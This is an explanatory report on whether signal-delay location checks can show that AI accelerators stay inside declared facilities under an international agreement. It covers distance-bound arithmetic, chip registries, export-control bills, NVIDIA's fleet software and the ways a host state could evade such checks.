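# Signal-delay location checks as evidence that AI chips stay in declared treaty facilities

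## Chips, declared facilities and location by signal delay

An AI accelerator is a processor built to do very large numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which make up most of the computation in modern artificial intelligence. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for computer graphics, and the best-known maker is the American company NVIDIA. Developers train and run large AI models on thousands of these chips connected in data centers. Governments treat the chips as a point of control because few companies can design or manufacture them and nobody can train a large model without them. The United States restricts their export to China and some other countries, and proposals for international agreements on AI development also use the chips as their starting point.

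Signal delay is one way to check where a chip is. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip replies, and the round-trip time sets a maximum distance between them. Interest in the method has come mainly from efforts to stop smuggling, where a regulator wants to know that a chip is not in a forbidden country. Verifying a treaty would be harder, because the check would have to show that chips stay inside particular data centers.

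### Why an agreement would keep chips in known places

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how governments such as those of the United States and China could each check that the other is keeping a bilateral agreement. It assumes that a cheater would have the resources of a state. One rule it examines is a limit on the size of training runs, since the amount of computation used to train a model is sometimes a rough proxy for its danger. To show that it is keeping to the limit, a data center could list what its chips did. The other side would test the list, for instance by re-running part of the declared work, and the operator would then argue that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. This argument requires an accurate count of the chips, because any chip that was moved elsewhere or never recorded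 could supply uncounted hours. The scheme therefore starts with locating the chips.

They advise tracking chips rather than hunting for secret data centers. A covert site may be hard to find, and advances in distributed training could let several modest clusters, of perhaps 5,000 chips each, carry out a large training run together. The chips come from a narrow supply chain that outsiders can monitor. The procedure is to locate the chips once, through the state's own report backed by inspection or by monitoring at the factory, and then to keep track of them with security cameras or remote checks that the chips respond to.

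A *declared facility* is a data center that a state has reported under an agreement as a place where it keeps its AI chips. The *host state* is the state on whose territory the facility stands. The *verifier* is whoever checks the claim: another state, an international body or, under export controls, a regulator or exporter. A *consolidated facility* is a declared facility into which the host state has moved chips from many sites, which declaration alone does not involve, so that the verifier has fewer places to watch. Scher and Thiergart list centralizing and tracking existing chips among the measures on which work must start early. They also favor concentrating chips in fewer countries, because fewer governments would then have to take part for verification to succeed. Consolidation could also make checks more practical, since a verifier could hardly place equipment beside every server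 room in a large country but might manage a short list of buildings.

The verifier also needs a list of chips and their reported locations. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes such a *chip registry* and credits the idea to 2023 proposals by Shavit and Baker. Each entry would hold a unique identifier such as a serial number, the company that bought the chip, and the country or site of deployment. Under an agreement, the last field would name a declared facility. The registry lets the verifier check whether a specific chip is where its owner reported it, whereas a delay measurement alone shows only that some chip is within a certain distance of a server.

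### One delay check from start to finish

Suppose the registry lists a chip, by serial number, at a particular data center. The verifier uses a *landmark*, a server at a known location that sends challenges and times the answers. The landmark generates a fresh random number, records the time and sends the number to the chip. Because the number is new, nobody can have prepared the answer beforehand. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the result. This is a form of *attestation*, a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity or state. Modern GPUs already have this feature, as Erich Grunewald of IAPS explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The landmark records when the answer arrives, and the verifier checks the signature against the public key on file for that chip. A valid signature means that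 something holding the chip's secret key answered this challenge. The time between sending the challenge and receiving the answer is the *round-trip time*.

The rest is arithmetic. If *T* is the round-trip time, *p* the time the verifier allows the chip for producing its answer, and *v* the speed of the fastest possible signal, then the chip can be no farther away than

*d* = *v* × (*T* − *p*) / 2.

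This *d* is the *distance bound*. Light in a vacuum travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 12 milliseconds and the allowance is 2 milliseconds, the signal had 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the landmark.

The verifier must choose values for both *v* and *p*, and a careless choice makes the bound false. Light in glass fiber moves at roughly two thirds of its vacuum speed, so a verifier who assumes fiber all the way would draw the circle in the example at 1,000 kilometers. That bound holds only if the other side has no faster route, such as a radio link through the air. Some verifiers might instead calibrate on speeds they observe on the ordinary internet, where congestion and routing add delay. IAPS warns that an adversary could then use dark fiber, meaning privately controlled optical cable, to answer sooner than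 the calibration predicts. A verifier can avoid this problem by using the speed of light in a vacuum and accepting a wider circle.

The allowance *p* works in the same way. The *response-time slack* is the amount by which *p* exceeds the shortest time in which anyone could produce an answer. Each millisecond of slack lets a cheat keep the chip up to 150 kilometers beyond the computed bound. A verifier can avoid this by setting *p* to zero, which again gives a wider circle that is certain to contain the chip.

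Measurement errors can only enlarge the distance bound, because congestion, a roundabout route, slow firmware and deliberate stalling all lengthen the round-trip time. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence of a chip's location, but a slow one is hardly evidence of anything. Grunewald gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A fast reply to a nearby landmark rules out that the chip is far away, but a slow reply would not show that it had gone to China. When several landmarks challenge the same chip, each reply places the chip within a circle around that landmark, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap, an area called the *uncertainty region*.

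These location checks are reliable only if the chip's key stays secret. Anyone who extracted the key could install it in a machine close to the landmark, and that machine's quick replies would make a chip on another continent appear to be nearby. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting the key as the main security problem of on-chip location checks. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel address the same weakness by proposing to recognize a GPU by measurable hardware traits instead of a stored key. They report re-identification accuracy of up to 100 percent, though only in small-scale tests.

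### Why GPS and IP addresses will not do

GPS is much more accurate than signal delay. According to IAPS, GPS is accurate to within 3 to 100 meters in most cases, and delay-based methods to within 10 to 1,000 kilometers, depending on the algorithm. But a GPS receiver calculates its own position from satellite signals and then reports it, so the verifier has to rely on a device held by the party under suspicion. IAPS says equipment costing about $200 is enough to forge the signals. GPS also needs a clear path from the satellites, and accelerators sit deep inside large buildings. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* gives the same two reasons for setting GPS aside.

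A chip's owner can defeat a location check based on its IP address, the number routers use to deliver traffic to a machine. Databases match these addresses to places, but if the owner sends the chip's traffic through a relay in another country, the recipient sees only the relay's address. IAPS groups IP addresses with Wi-Fi networks and mobile phone masts as methods that infer position from surrounding infrastructure, which IAPS considers unreliable and insecure.

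A relay is much less effective against a delay check. It can pass the challenge along, but only the real chip can sign it, so the message still has to travel to the chip and back, and the detour lengthens the round-trip time. Advocates of delay checks accept a large loss of accuracy in exchange for this protection.

The value of the protection depends on the adversary. IAPS thinks GPS or network addresses probably suffice for a closely regulated company that fears being caught, but fail once the owner has a moderate incentive to cheat. Delay checks hold up better, though IAPS still considers them open to manipulation by moderately and highly advanced opponents. It is more confident that delay checks combined with a central registry would make large-scale spoofing impractical for most actors other than nation-states. That favorable assessment was made for smugglers, and it does not carry over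 to the opponent Scher and Thiergart have in mind, because the suspected cheat in an agreement between states is a nation-state.

### The method in export control

Most of the practical work has come from the American effort to stop accelerators from reaching China. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the US Senate on 8 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House bill of the same name a week later. Cotton's bill would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require that every advanced AI chip have a location verification mechanism before export. License holders would also have to report credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the location given in the license application.

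The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a writer who disclaims any legal training, quotes the committee's version and shows that the mandate had loosened. The deadline had grown to one year, and on-site inspection was one of about four options from which the Commerce Department could choose. A delay check was another.

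Huizenga offered a closely related text in the US Congress in June 2026, the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It lets the Secretary accept periodic audits at the buyer's approved destination, periodic statements by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server", or any other mechanism that gives significant confidence. It does not oblige the Secretary to require a kill switch or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States.

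The amendment also requires the mechanism to establish whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", a term that covers countries under an American arms embargo and any other country the Secretary names. A chip that moves from one warehouse to another in a permitted country could pass this test. The amendment does not require the delay check to locate chips more precisely, but other provisions do deal with specific locations. Audits take place at a particular approved destination, and the Secretary may keep a record of each chip's location and current user, which would amount to a chip registry.

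The bill is not yet law. In early December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The article cited unnamed people familiar with the talks. The final wording had not yet come out.

Industry's stance has shifted. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But according to Infobae, Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Foster added that they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm it.

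In December 2025, NVIDIA presented Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for owners of its data center chips. According to TRT World, an NVIDIA official told reporters at about that time that new fleet-monitoring software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with the company's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* links the feature to NVIDIA's opt-in fleet software. Infobae reports that NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could indicate a chip's location at the country level, but did not say whether the tool would be used against smuggling.

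NVIDIA's published technical description covers the service's other functions in some detail but does not explain how the service determines a location. The operator installs a small program, the agent, on the machines that host the GPUs, and it streams readings such as temperature and power use to a cloud service. For integrity checks, which run daily or on demand, the agent gathers GPU measurements signed with certificates held on the device, and a remote service compares them with the expected values. These signed checks work only on the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, although the service also supports the older Hopper chips. According to the description, operators can view their fleet by groups of machines "enrolled in the same physical or cloud location". This wording suggests that any location label finer than a country comes from the customer's own enrollment.

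On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. NVIDIA says customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their products when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control agency, audits them. It says the software already covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. NVIDIA gave no timetable and did not specify how auditors would verify location, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes. The company will also keep visiting customers' sites to confirm that chips remain where they are allowed to be.

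Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) independently compared the candidate methods in September 2026 on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that a centralized delay-based system, with physical inspections to follow up leads, would be the most robust and feasible choice. Its researchers propose that a certified third party run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest. They also think the method has significant shortcomings that have had too little attention.

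IAPS expected a software-only scheme to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, but Transformer also attributes to IAPS an estimate that 100 to 500 new landmark servers would be needed, at about $25,000 a year each. Those servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, so the $1 million estimate can hardly include a worldwide network of them. CSET considers the cost feasible but "non-trivial", though even $12.5 million a year is small compared with the price of the chips.

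All these schemes use delay measurements only to detect chips that have been moved to the wrong country. Verifying that chips stay in declared facilities would require detecting a move as short as across the street. This raises the question of whether a method designed to tell countries apart can establish anything about which building a chip is in.

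## Ruling out a country and confirming a building

Delay measurements can support either an *exclusion claim*, that a chip is not in a forbidden area such as China, or a *containment claim*, that it is inside a particular facility, such as one data center in Malaysia. IAPS lists these as separate uses of location checks. It thinks the exclusion check is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, but that a scheme to locate any chip securely still has unsolved problems.

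Policy proposals often need location checks only to rule out a country. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend chip geolocation as one way for governments to account for their chips and stop smuggling to terrorists and small pariah states. They rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain rival superpowers. An agreement that keeps chips in declared facilities needs checks that can confirm the chips are in those buildings.

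### What each claim requires

The verifier combines the distance bounds from all its landmarks into an uncertainty region. It can rule out a forbidden area if the region doesn't touch that area, even if the region is enormous and covers several permitted countries.

IAPS gives a rough test of whether exclusion can work for a particular place. Let *L* be the permitted place, *R* any restricted place and *D* the distance bound. Then *L* is "in coverage" if

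min ‖*L* − *R*‖ > *D*,

which means that even the nearest restricted place is farther from *L* than the distance bound. The test is exact if the landmark stands at *L*. If the landmark is somewhere else, the circle has its center there, and what counts is the distance from the landmark to the nearest restricted place. A verifier who still wants to measure from *L* can stay safe by adding the distance between *L* and the landmark to *D*.

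IAPS works through an example using real delays between data centers. A Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the closest landmark is in Osaka. Signals take 4.665 milliseconds one way on average. Light travels through fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip is within 933 kilometers of Osaka and therefore not in China. If the company had resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time would be about 24.24 milliseconds, which would only place the chip within 4,848 kilometers of Osaka. The regulator could no longer rule out China and would have a reason to investigate.

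The circle has a radius of 933 kilometers and covers about 2.7 million square kilometers, which is precise enough for the regulator. However, the result depends on the assumed signal speed. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the same delay allows a radius of 1,400 kilometers, which would include Shanghai, about 1,360 kilometers from Osaka.

To confirm that a chip is inside a facility, a location check must rule out everywhere outside it, including places just beyond the fence. The uncertainty region must therefore lie entirely within the facility, which requires a distance bound smaller than the facility itself.

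The region could perhaps extend past the fence, as long as it contained no other place with the electricity, cooling and (usually) network connection that the chips need. But the verifier would then have to know about every such place in the region, and delay measurements give no information about buildings.

A check showing that a chip could be at its declared facility is easy to mistake for proof of containment, which requires showing that the chip could not be anywhere else. Most delay-based schemes come from cloud computing, where a customer wants to know that a provider has not moved data to a cheaper country. IAPS discusses one by Gondree and Peterson, who argued in 2013 that attacks which inflate the uncertainty region do not affect their method, because they only check that the stated location falls within that region. IAPS observes that Gondree and Peterson do not seem to mind if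 other locations fall within it too.

### From a country to a campus

The area of a circle grows with the square of its radius, so even a distance bound that looks fairly tight on a map of Asia covers a lot of land. The table compares three such bounds with a circular campus 1 kilometer across, which covers about 0.8 square kilometers.

| Distance bound | Area of the circle | Area as a multiple of the campus |
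|---|---|---|
| 100 km | about 31,400 km² | 40,000 |
| 10 km | about 314 km² | 400 |
| 1 km | about 3.1 km² | 4 |

Suppose a state has declared such a campus and keeps 100,000 chips there. The nearest ordinary landmark is 60 kilometers away. An industrial building 15 kilometers from the campus has a strong power connection and could serve as an undeclared site.

A circle around the landmark needs a radius of at least 60 kilometers to include the campus, so it covers at least 11,300 square kilometers, more than 14,000 times the area of the campus. This is the best case for a single landmark, because it assumes a perfectly straight connection and a chip that answers instantly.

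The undeclared building is between 45 and 75 kilometers from the landmark, depending on its direction from the campus. If it is on the near side of the campus, it falls inside even the smallest possible circle. A chip there could answer sooner than a chip on the campus, and the host state could delay the reply to match the expected timing. If the building is on the far side, the signal travels up to 15 kilometers farther each way, which adds at most a tenth of a millisecond to the round trip at the vacuum speed of light. Landmarks in other directions would shrink the uncertainty region, but how much depends on how closely internet delays follow distance.

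### How much one reading proves

Probabilities show what a single reading is worth. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from measurements. Call a reading *compatible* if the chip answers within the time limit the verifier has set for chips on the campus. Suppose that a compatible reading has

- a probability of 0.95 if the chip stayed on the campus,
- a probability of 0.02 if the host state moved it 1,000 kilometers abroad,
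- a probability of 0.95 if the host state moved it to the building 15 kilometers away.

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the reading if the chip stayed, divided by its probability if the chip moved. The verifier multiplies its earlier odds that the chip stayed rather than moved by this ratio to get the new odds. For a move abroad, the ratio is 0.95/0.02, or 47.5, so the reading is strong evidence that the chip stayed. For a nearby move, the ratio is 0.95/0.95, or 1, so the reading doesn't change the odds.

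Suppose the verifier starts out 90 percent sure that the chip stayed and gives each of the two moves a 5 percent chance. After one compatible reading, the chance that the chip went abroad drops to about 0.1 percent. The chance that it went to the nearby building rises slightly, to 5.3 percent, because the probabilities must still add up to 100 percent. The verifier is now almost 95 percent sure that the chip stayed, and nearly all the remaining doubt is about the nearby building.

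More readings do not reduce that doubt, because each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so leaves the odds unchanged. This includes incompatible readings, which have a probability of 0.05 whether the chip is on the campus or in the building. Repetition would help if the nearby move made even a modest difference to the timing. If the move cut the chance of a compatible reading to 0.5, ten independent compatible readings would give a combined likelihood ratio of about 600.

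Repeated readings also provide less evidence against a move abroad than independent readings would. Two independent readings would raise the ratio from 47 to more than 2,000. But a chip 1,000 kilometers away cannot answer in the time light needs to travel 60 kilometers and back. If the time limit is anywhere near that strict, the 2 percent chance of a compatible reading must come from other failures, such as a stolen key or a landmark under the host state's control. Those failures persist from one check to the next, so the verifier cannot multiply by 47 for each new reading.

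A verifier could also record how long each chip usually takes to answer and investigate if the time suddenly grows or shrinks, as IAPS suggests. This could reveal a move too short for the distance bound to catch, but IAPS warns that changes in the data center's connections or in internet routing could also alter the response time. A host state that plans ahead can defeat the check by delaying every reply by a fraction of a millisecond from the first day, then shortening the delay after the move to make up for the longer route. The 0.95 for the nearby move assumes either that the host state takes this precaution or that the network is too noisy for the difference to show.

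### Three ways to break the rule

A treaty has to forbid all unauthorized moves, including short ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft such a treaty in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities, and they acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist. The draft would give each state 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities. The H100 is an NVIDIA AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. States could not split up or conceal clusters to get under the limit, and they would have to consolidate further if the treaty's technical body asked.

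Each state would also submit a register giving the location, type and number of the chips in these clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. It would have to give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, "whether domestic or international", and get the technical body's approval before moving the chips. Inspectors could watch the move. Only emergency transfers could go ahead without advance notice.

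A host state could break these rules in three ways, and a delay check is not equally good at catching them.

*Removal abroad* means taking chips out of the host state, perhaps to a country outside the agreement. This is similar to the smuggling case, and a delay check should detect it if the distance is large. The drawback for the host state is that it has to move the chips across a border and trust another government to keep quiet about them.

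*Removal to a hidden site nearby* avoids both problems. The host state controls the roads, the power supply and the police, and trucking the chips there may take less than half an hour. In the campus example, a compatible reading is as likely after this breach as it is if the chips have stayed in place, so its likelihood ratio is 1. If a verifier relies on delay checks, a well-informed host state has a reason to choose this kind of breach.

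*Transfer between declared sites* undermines the accounting at each site, even though the chips stay in places the verifier knows about. If 5,000 chips arrive at a data center without notice, the site gains 120,000 chip-hours a day that its declared count does not include. Whether a delay check detects the move depends on the distance between the sites. If they are 1,000 kilometers apart, a fast reply to a landmark near the wrong site proves that the chip has moved, but if they are in the same city, a fast reply probably can't show which site the chip is in.

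How easily a delay check can detect a move depends on how far the chip has traveled. A 1,000-kilometer move is as easy to detect within a large country as across a border, and a short move across a border can be as hard to detect as one across town.

### A border city, a desert and a metropolitan area

Gdansk in Poland is about 100 kilometers from Kaliningrad, a Russian city separated from the rest of Russia. IAPS uses the two cities to show how hard it can be to rule out a country near its border. An owner could register a chip in Gdansk, keep it in Kaliningrad, and slow its replies until the uncertainty region covered both cities. IAPS proposes a strict time limit. If a reply takes longer, the regulator no longer considers a forbidden location ruled out.

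If the landmark is in Gdansk, ruling out everywhere 100 kilometers or more away means the whole round trip must take less than two thirds of a millisecond, the time light in a vacuum takes to travel that distance and back. An honest chip that needs longer than this to sign its answer would fail. The limit would have to be even stricter, because the Russian border is closer to Gdansk than the city of Kaliningrad is. If the chip passed, the verifier would know that it was not in Russia but would have learned almost nothing about which building in northern Poland it was in.

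An isolated desert campus offers the best chance of meeting the weaker containment condition. Suppose the nearest town is 200 kilometers away and a single power line leads to the site. The uncertainty region extends far beyond the fence, but most of it is empty, so a verifier with good satellite images might conclude that the chips could run only on the campus. That reasoning is sound if the images are complete, but most of the evidence then comes from the images rather than the signal delays.

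A remote campus, however, is likely to be far from any landmark, because landmarks are usually in places with many network connections. A single landmark 300 kilometers away leaves a circle of at least 280,000 square kilometers to survey. The survey would also have to find very small sites. Servers for these chips commonly hold eight each, so three servers would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips, and an outbuilding with a generator could house them.

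Now suppose a metropolitan area contains two declared campuses, A and B, 20 kilometers apart. The registry places a chip at A, but the chip's reply is equally compatible with both campuses, so the verifier cannot tell whether the registry entry is correct. If the region contained no other suitable buildings, the verifier could at least say the chip was at one of the two campuses. That might satisfy an agreement that limits only the state's total computing power, but it would not satisfy the draft treaty.

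A large city contains other buildings that could house AI chips, including ordinary commercial data centers with power, cooling and fast connections. Scher and Thiergart note that a state could hide AI chips among other computers. In a city, the verifier therefore cannot confirm that a chip is in any declared campus, let alone which one. Consolidating a host state's chips in or near a large city shortens inspection trips, but it also places the facility among other buildings where missing chips could run.

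### If someone else finds the hidden sites

A treaty may not need delay checks precise enough to show which building a chip is in. If the checks show that every registered chip is still in the host state, and satellites, intelligence agencies and informants would find any undeclared data center there, then chips in use must be in declared facilities, because they could not run anywhere else in the country. This argument is valid, and it applies the weaker containment condition to a whole country.

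The method then depends on how well the verifier can find hidden sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest that searches may work for data centers with more than 50,000 chips, but they expect smaller ones to be too easy to hide. A host state that secretly moved all 100,000 chips from the example campus into one building might be caught, but if it moved 5,000, it would have a substantial cluster far below that size. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips because hidden data centers are hard to find, so a tracking method that works only if the verifier finds them by other means does not solve that problem.

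Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also doubt that searching for buildings is enough to find hidden clusters. They treat satellite images and inspections of suspected sites as supplements to stronger methods, since a state could put a data center underground, under water or inside what looks like another kind of facility. They rely more on whistleblowers, intelligence work and tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. Those methods can work even when each cluster is small.

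Baker and colleagues distinguish undeclared use of known clusters from the existence of unknown ones, and they argue that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part. A government that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be discovered. Suppose, again for illustration, that delay checks would catch 98 percent of chip removals to other countries, while searches would find 30 percent of hidden sites. The host state would build a hidden site, and its chance of being caught would be 30 percent even if delay checks improved to 99.9 percent.

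The objection is right that if delay checks keep moved chips within a certain distance of the campus, the searchers can concentrate on that area instead of the whole country. In the example, a bound of 100 kilometers would leave them about 31,400 square kilometers to search, and a bound of 65 kilometers would leave about 13,300.

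## How precisely internet delays can place a chip

Whether a verifier could really obtain a bound of 65 or 100 kilometers depends on how closely internet delays follow distance.

### From milliseconds to kilometers

The maximum distance to the chip is the signal speed times half the travel time, where the travel time is the round-trip time minus any allowance for processing. Internet traffic often takes one route out and another back, but the limit still holds because it depends only on the total time.

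If no time is allowed for processing, each millisecond of round-trip delay means the chip could be up to 100 kilometers away at the speed of light in fiber, or 150 kilometers at its speed in a vacuum. Real traffic is slower. *CPV*, a 2015 paper by Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot on checking where internet users are, cites an estimate that packets cross the internet at about 4/9 of the vacuum speed of light. A 10-millisecond round trip therefore gives a bound of 1,500 kilometers at the vacuum speed, 1,000 kilometers at the fiber speed and about 670 kilometers at the estimated internet speed.

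| Assumed speed | Distance bound | What would make the bound false |
|---|---|---|
| Typical internet traffic (4/9 of vacuum speed) | 667 km | an unusually direct connection |
| Light in fiber (2/3 of vacuum speed) | 1,000 km | a radio or laser link through air or space |
| Light in a vacuum | 1,500 km | no signal is faster |

Each row of the table gives a bound 50% wider than the row above it. Only the bound based on the speed of light in a vacuum is safe against a host state that can build any link it likes.

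The vacuum bound is safe, but it overstates a chip's distance even on a perfect network. Data centers connect to the internet by fiber, which carries light at about two-thirds of its vacuum speed, so a chip that answers instantly over a perfectly straight cable still gets a bound 1.5 times its true distance. In the running example, the nearest landmark is 60 kilometers from the campus, so the ideal round trip takes 0.6 milliseconds and the vacuum bound is 90 kilometers.

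Assuming that signals travel at vacuum speed is safer, but it also makes compliant chips fail more often. Suppose the verifier wants to exclude every place 1,000 kilometers or more from a landmark. It can accept replies that take up to 10 milliseconds if it assumes fiber speed, but only up to 6.7 milliseconds if it assumes vacuum speed. A compliant chip that needs 8 milliseconds would pass the first limit and fail the second. After a moderate amount of experimenting with real ping times, IAPS expected such failures "quite often", perhaps in more than half of cases. If half of all compliant chips fail, inspectors can't use failures to decide where to look.

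### Detours, queues and calibration

Internet traffic seldom follows a straight line, because commercial agreements between network operators shape its route as much as the cables do. IAPS describes a packet from Moscow to New York that might pass through St. Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, traveling about 11,050 kilometers to cover a straight-line distance of 7,500. In another IAPS example, the average round trip from Seoul takes about 356 milliseconds to Shanghai and 349 to Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away.

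Measurements from August 2026 show that detours vary too much between routes for a single correction factor to work. *Taipei, Taiwan → Tokyo, Japan RTT* (2026) gives a fastest round trip of 30.57 milliseconds between cities 2,101 kilometers apart. At fiber speed, that time puts the upper bound on distance at 3,057 kilometers, about 950 kilometers too high. *Los Angeles, USA → Tokyo, Japan RTT* (2026) gives a fastest round trip of 97.1 milliseconds over 8,834 kilometers, which makes the bound about 875 kilometers too high. The average round trip took 1.55 times the ideal fiber time on the Taipei route and 1.17 times on the Los Angeles route.

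Routers also queue packets when a line is busy, so the delay varies from one packet to the next. Queues can only add time, so the verifier can send many pings and use the fastest reply without making the bound false. On the Taipei route, the fastest of 50 replies was 1.3 milliseconds quicker than the average, which tightens the bound by about 130 kilometers at fiber speed. On the Los Angeles route, using the fastest reply tightens it by about 410 kilometers. But a permanent detour lengthens every reply, and the fastest Taipei reply was still 10 milliseconds slower than light in a straight fiber.

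Calibration can partly correct for detours. The landmarks' locations are known, so measuring the delays between them shows which distances go with which delays. Gueye and three colleagues introduced constraint-based geolocation in 2004. For each landmark, this method plots the delays and distances to all the others and draws a straight line that gives the greatest likely distance for each delay. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) replaces the line with a curve that follows the outermost points and never falls as the delay grows.

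In one plot by Sheng and colleagues, a delay of 30 milliseconds corresponds to distances from about 400 to 1,500 kilometers. They first calibrated on servers within 2,000 kilometers of a landmark, then found that some more distant servers answered just as quickly. They had to add servers as far as 3,500 kilometers away, because a curve fitted without them would have underestimated the distance to a faraway machine.

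Calibration makes a large difference. Sheng and colleagues used 450 landmarks to check honest machines in the United States. They could confine about 95 percent of the machines to within 1,000 kilometers of the claimed location with their own curve, 85 percent with the straight line of constraint-based geolocation, and only 67 percent with the speed of light in fiber. Using the speed of light in a vacuum would confine even fewer. IAPS's rough guess about failing chips therefore looks plausible, at least where the limit is strict.

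But a calibrated curve is based only on connections the landmarks have measured, and faster ones may exist. In a later memo on implementation, IAPS proposes a curve that lies above about 95 percent of the observed points. Roughly one pair of machines in twenty would then be farther apart than the curve allows, even if no one cheated. That error rate is acceptable for a regulator looking for leads, but too high for a treaty verifier who needs a guarantee that a chip has not moved.

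### Combining several landmarks

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a survey of on-chip governance tools, describes two ways to combine readings. A verifier can use past data to map how probable each location is for each landmark, then pick the location that best fits all the readings. Or it can start from the claimed location and calculate how far away the chip could be in every direction. The second method suits a treaty better because the registry already names the site, and a best guess can be wrong by an unknown amount.

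Sheng and colleagues do the calculation as follows. Let *s* be the distance from a landmark to the claimed site and *d* the distance bound. Draw a line from the landmark through the site and out the other side. In a direction at angle α to that line, the chip can be at most

*r* = √(*d*² − *s*² sin² α) − *s* cos α

from the site. For each direction the verifier keeps the smallest *r* that any landmark gives. The largest of these values, over all directions, is the farthest the chip could be from where it should be. Sheng and colleagues call this the uncertainty. If they suspect that some landmarks are lying, they discard the tightest readings, which makes the result larger.

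In the running example, *s* is 60 kilometers. If the reply takes 0.7 milliseconds, a tenth of a millisecond longer than the ideal, *d* is 70 kilometers at fiber speed. The chip could be 10 kilometers beyond the campus, 36 kilometers to either side, or 130 kilometers from the campus on the far side of the landmark.

Three such landmarks, evenly spaced around the campus, reduce the uncertainty to just under 17 kilometers. The region where the chip could be extends farthest toward each landmark, so an undeclared building 15 kilometers away in one of those directions would still fall inside it. Ruling out every location outside the 1-kilometer campus would require each reply to arrive within about 2.5 microseconds of the ideal time. That margin would have to cover the delays from every bend in the cable, every router and the chip's own response.

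If the verifier calculates distances using the vacuum speed of light, the three landmarks can't rule out the building. Even with perfectly straight fiber and instant answers, each distance bound is 90 kilometers, and the region extends 30 to about 43 kilometers from the campus, depending on direction. More landmarks at the same distance would at best shrink it to a circle with a 30-kilometer radius. To shrink it further, the verifier would have to use closer landmarks or accept an assumption about how fast the host state's links are.

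### The Tokyo chip

IAPS's example of a chip in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka uses a delay of 4.665 milliseconds, which IAPS describes as the average one-way time. If that were the round-trip time, the maximum possible distance between them would be 467 kilometers instead of 933.

The label is probably right. The data come from WonderNetwork, a network-testing company whose *Global Ping Statistics* gives averages of 30 pings between its servers. Its *Detailed Ping data between Tokyo and Caracas* lists the tool as the standard Unix ping program, which measures round trips. IAPS therefore seems to have halved a round trip of about 9.33 milliseconds. A listing by CAIDA, an internet research center in San Diego, supports this with a figure of 9 milliseconds between Osaka and a measuring point at Narita, outside Tokyo.

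The circle around Osaka, which has a radius of 933 kilometers, narrowly excludes China. China's nearest point, where its border meets those of Russia and North Korea, is about 960 kilometers from Osaka. Part of North Korea is inside the circle. IAPS acknowledges this in a footnote but thinks a chip there probably couldn't respond in time because the country's internet connections are so poor.

If the regulator assumes signals can travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, a reply must arrive within 6.4 milliseconds to exclude that corner of China. The chip in Tokyo takes 9.33 milliseconds, so it fails the test even though it is in its declared location. The regulator would then have to use a closer landmark, assume that signals travel no faster than they do in fiber, or investigate a company that has done nothing wrong.

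The same circle covers most of South Korea and nearly all of Honshu, Japan's main island. A chip in Kyoto or Nagoya, both between Tokyo and Osaka, could respond to the landmark sooner than the chip in Tokyo does. The reading can therefore confirm that the chip is outside China, but it cannot rule out any data center in central Japan.

### What published tests achieved

Accuracy figures for delay methods mix two quantities. The *error* is the distance between a method's best guess and the true location. Researchers can calculate it only for machines whose location they know. The *uncertainty* is how far a machine could be from its claimed location, given the readings. A method with a small typical error can still leave a large area where the machine could be.

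The smallest error figures are medians. According to IAPS's memo, Ma and colleagues reached a median error below 10 kilometers in 2023 with excellent landmark coverage. VerLoc, which Kohls and Diaz published in 2022, reached a median error below 100 kilometers in Europe, according to the same memo, using 80 landmarks drawn from a network of 3,500 nodes.
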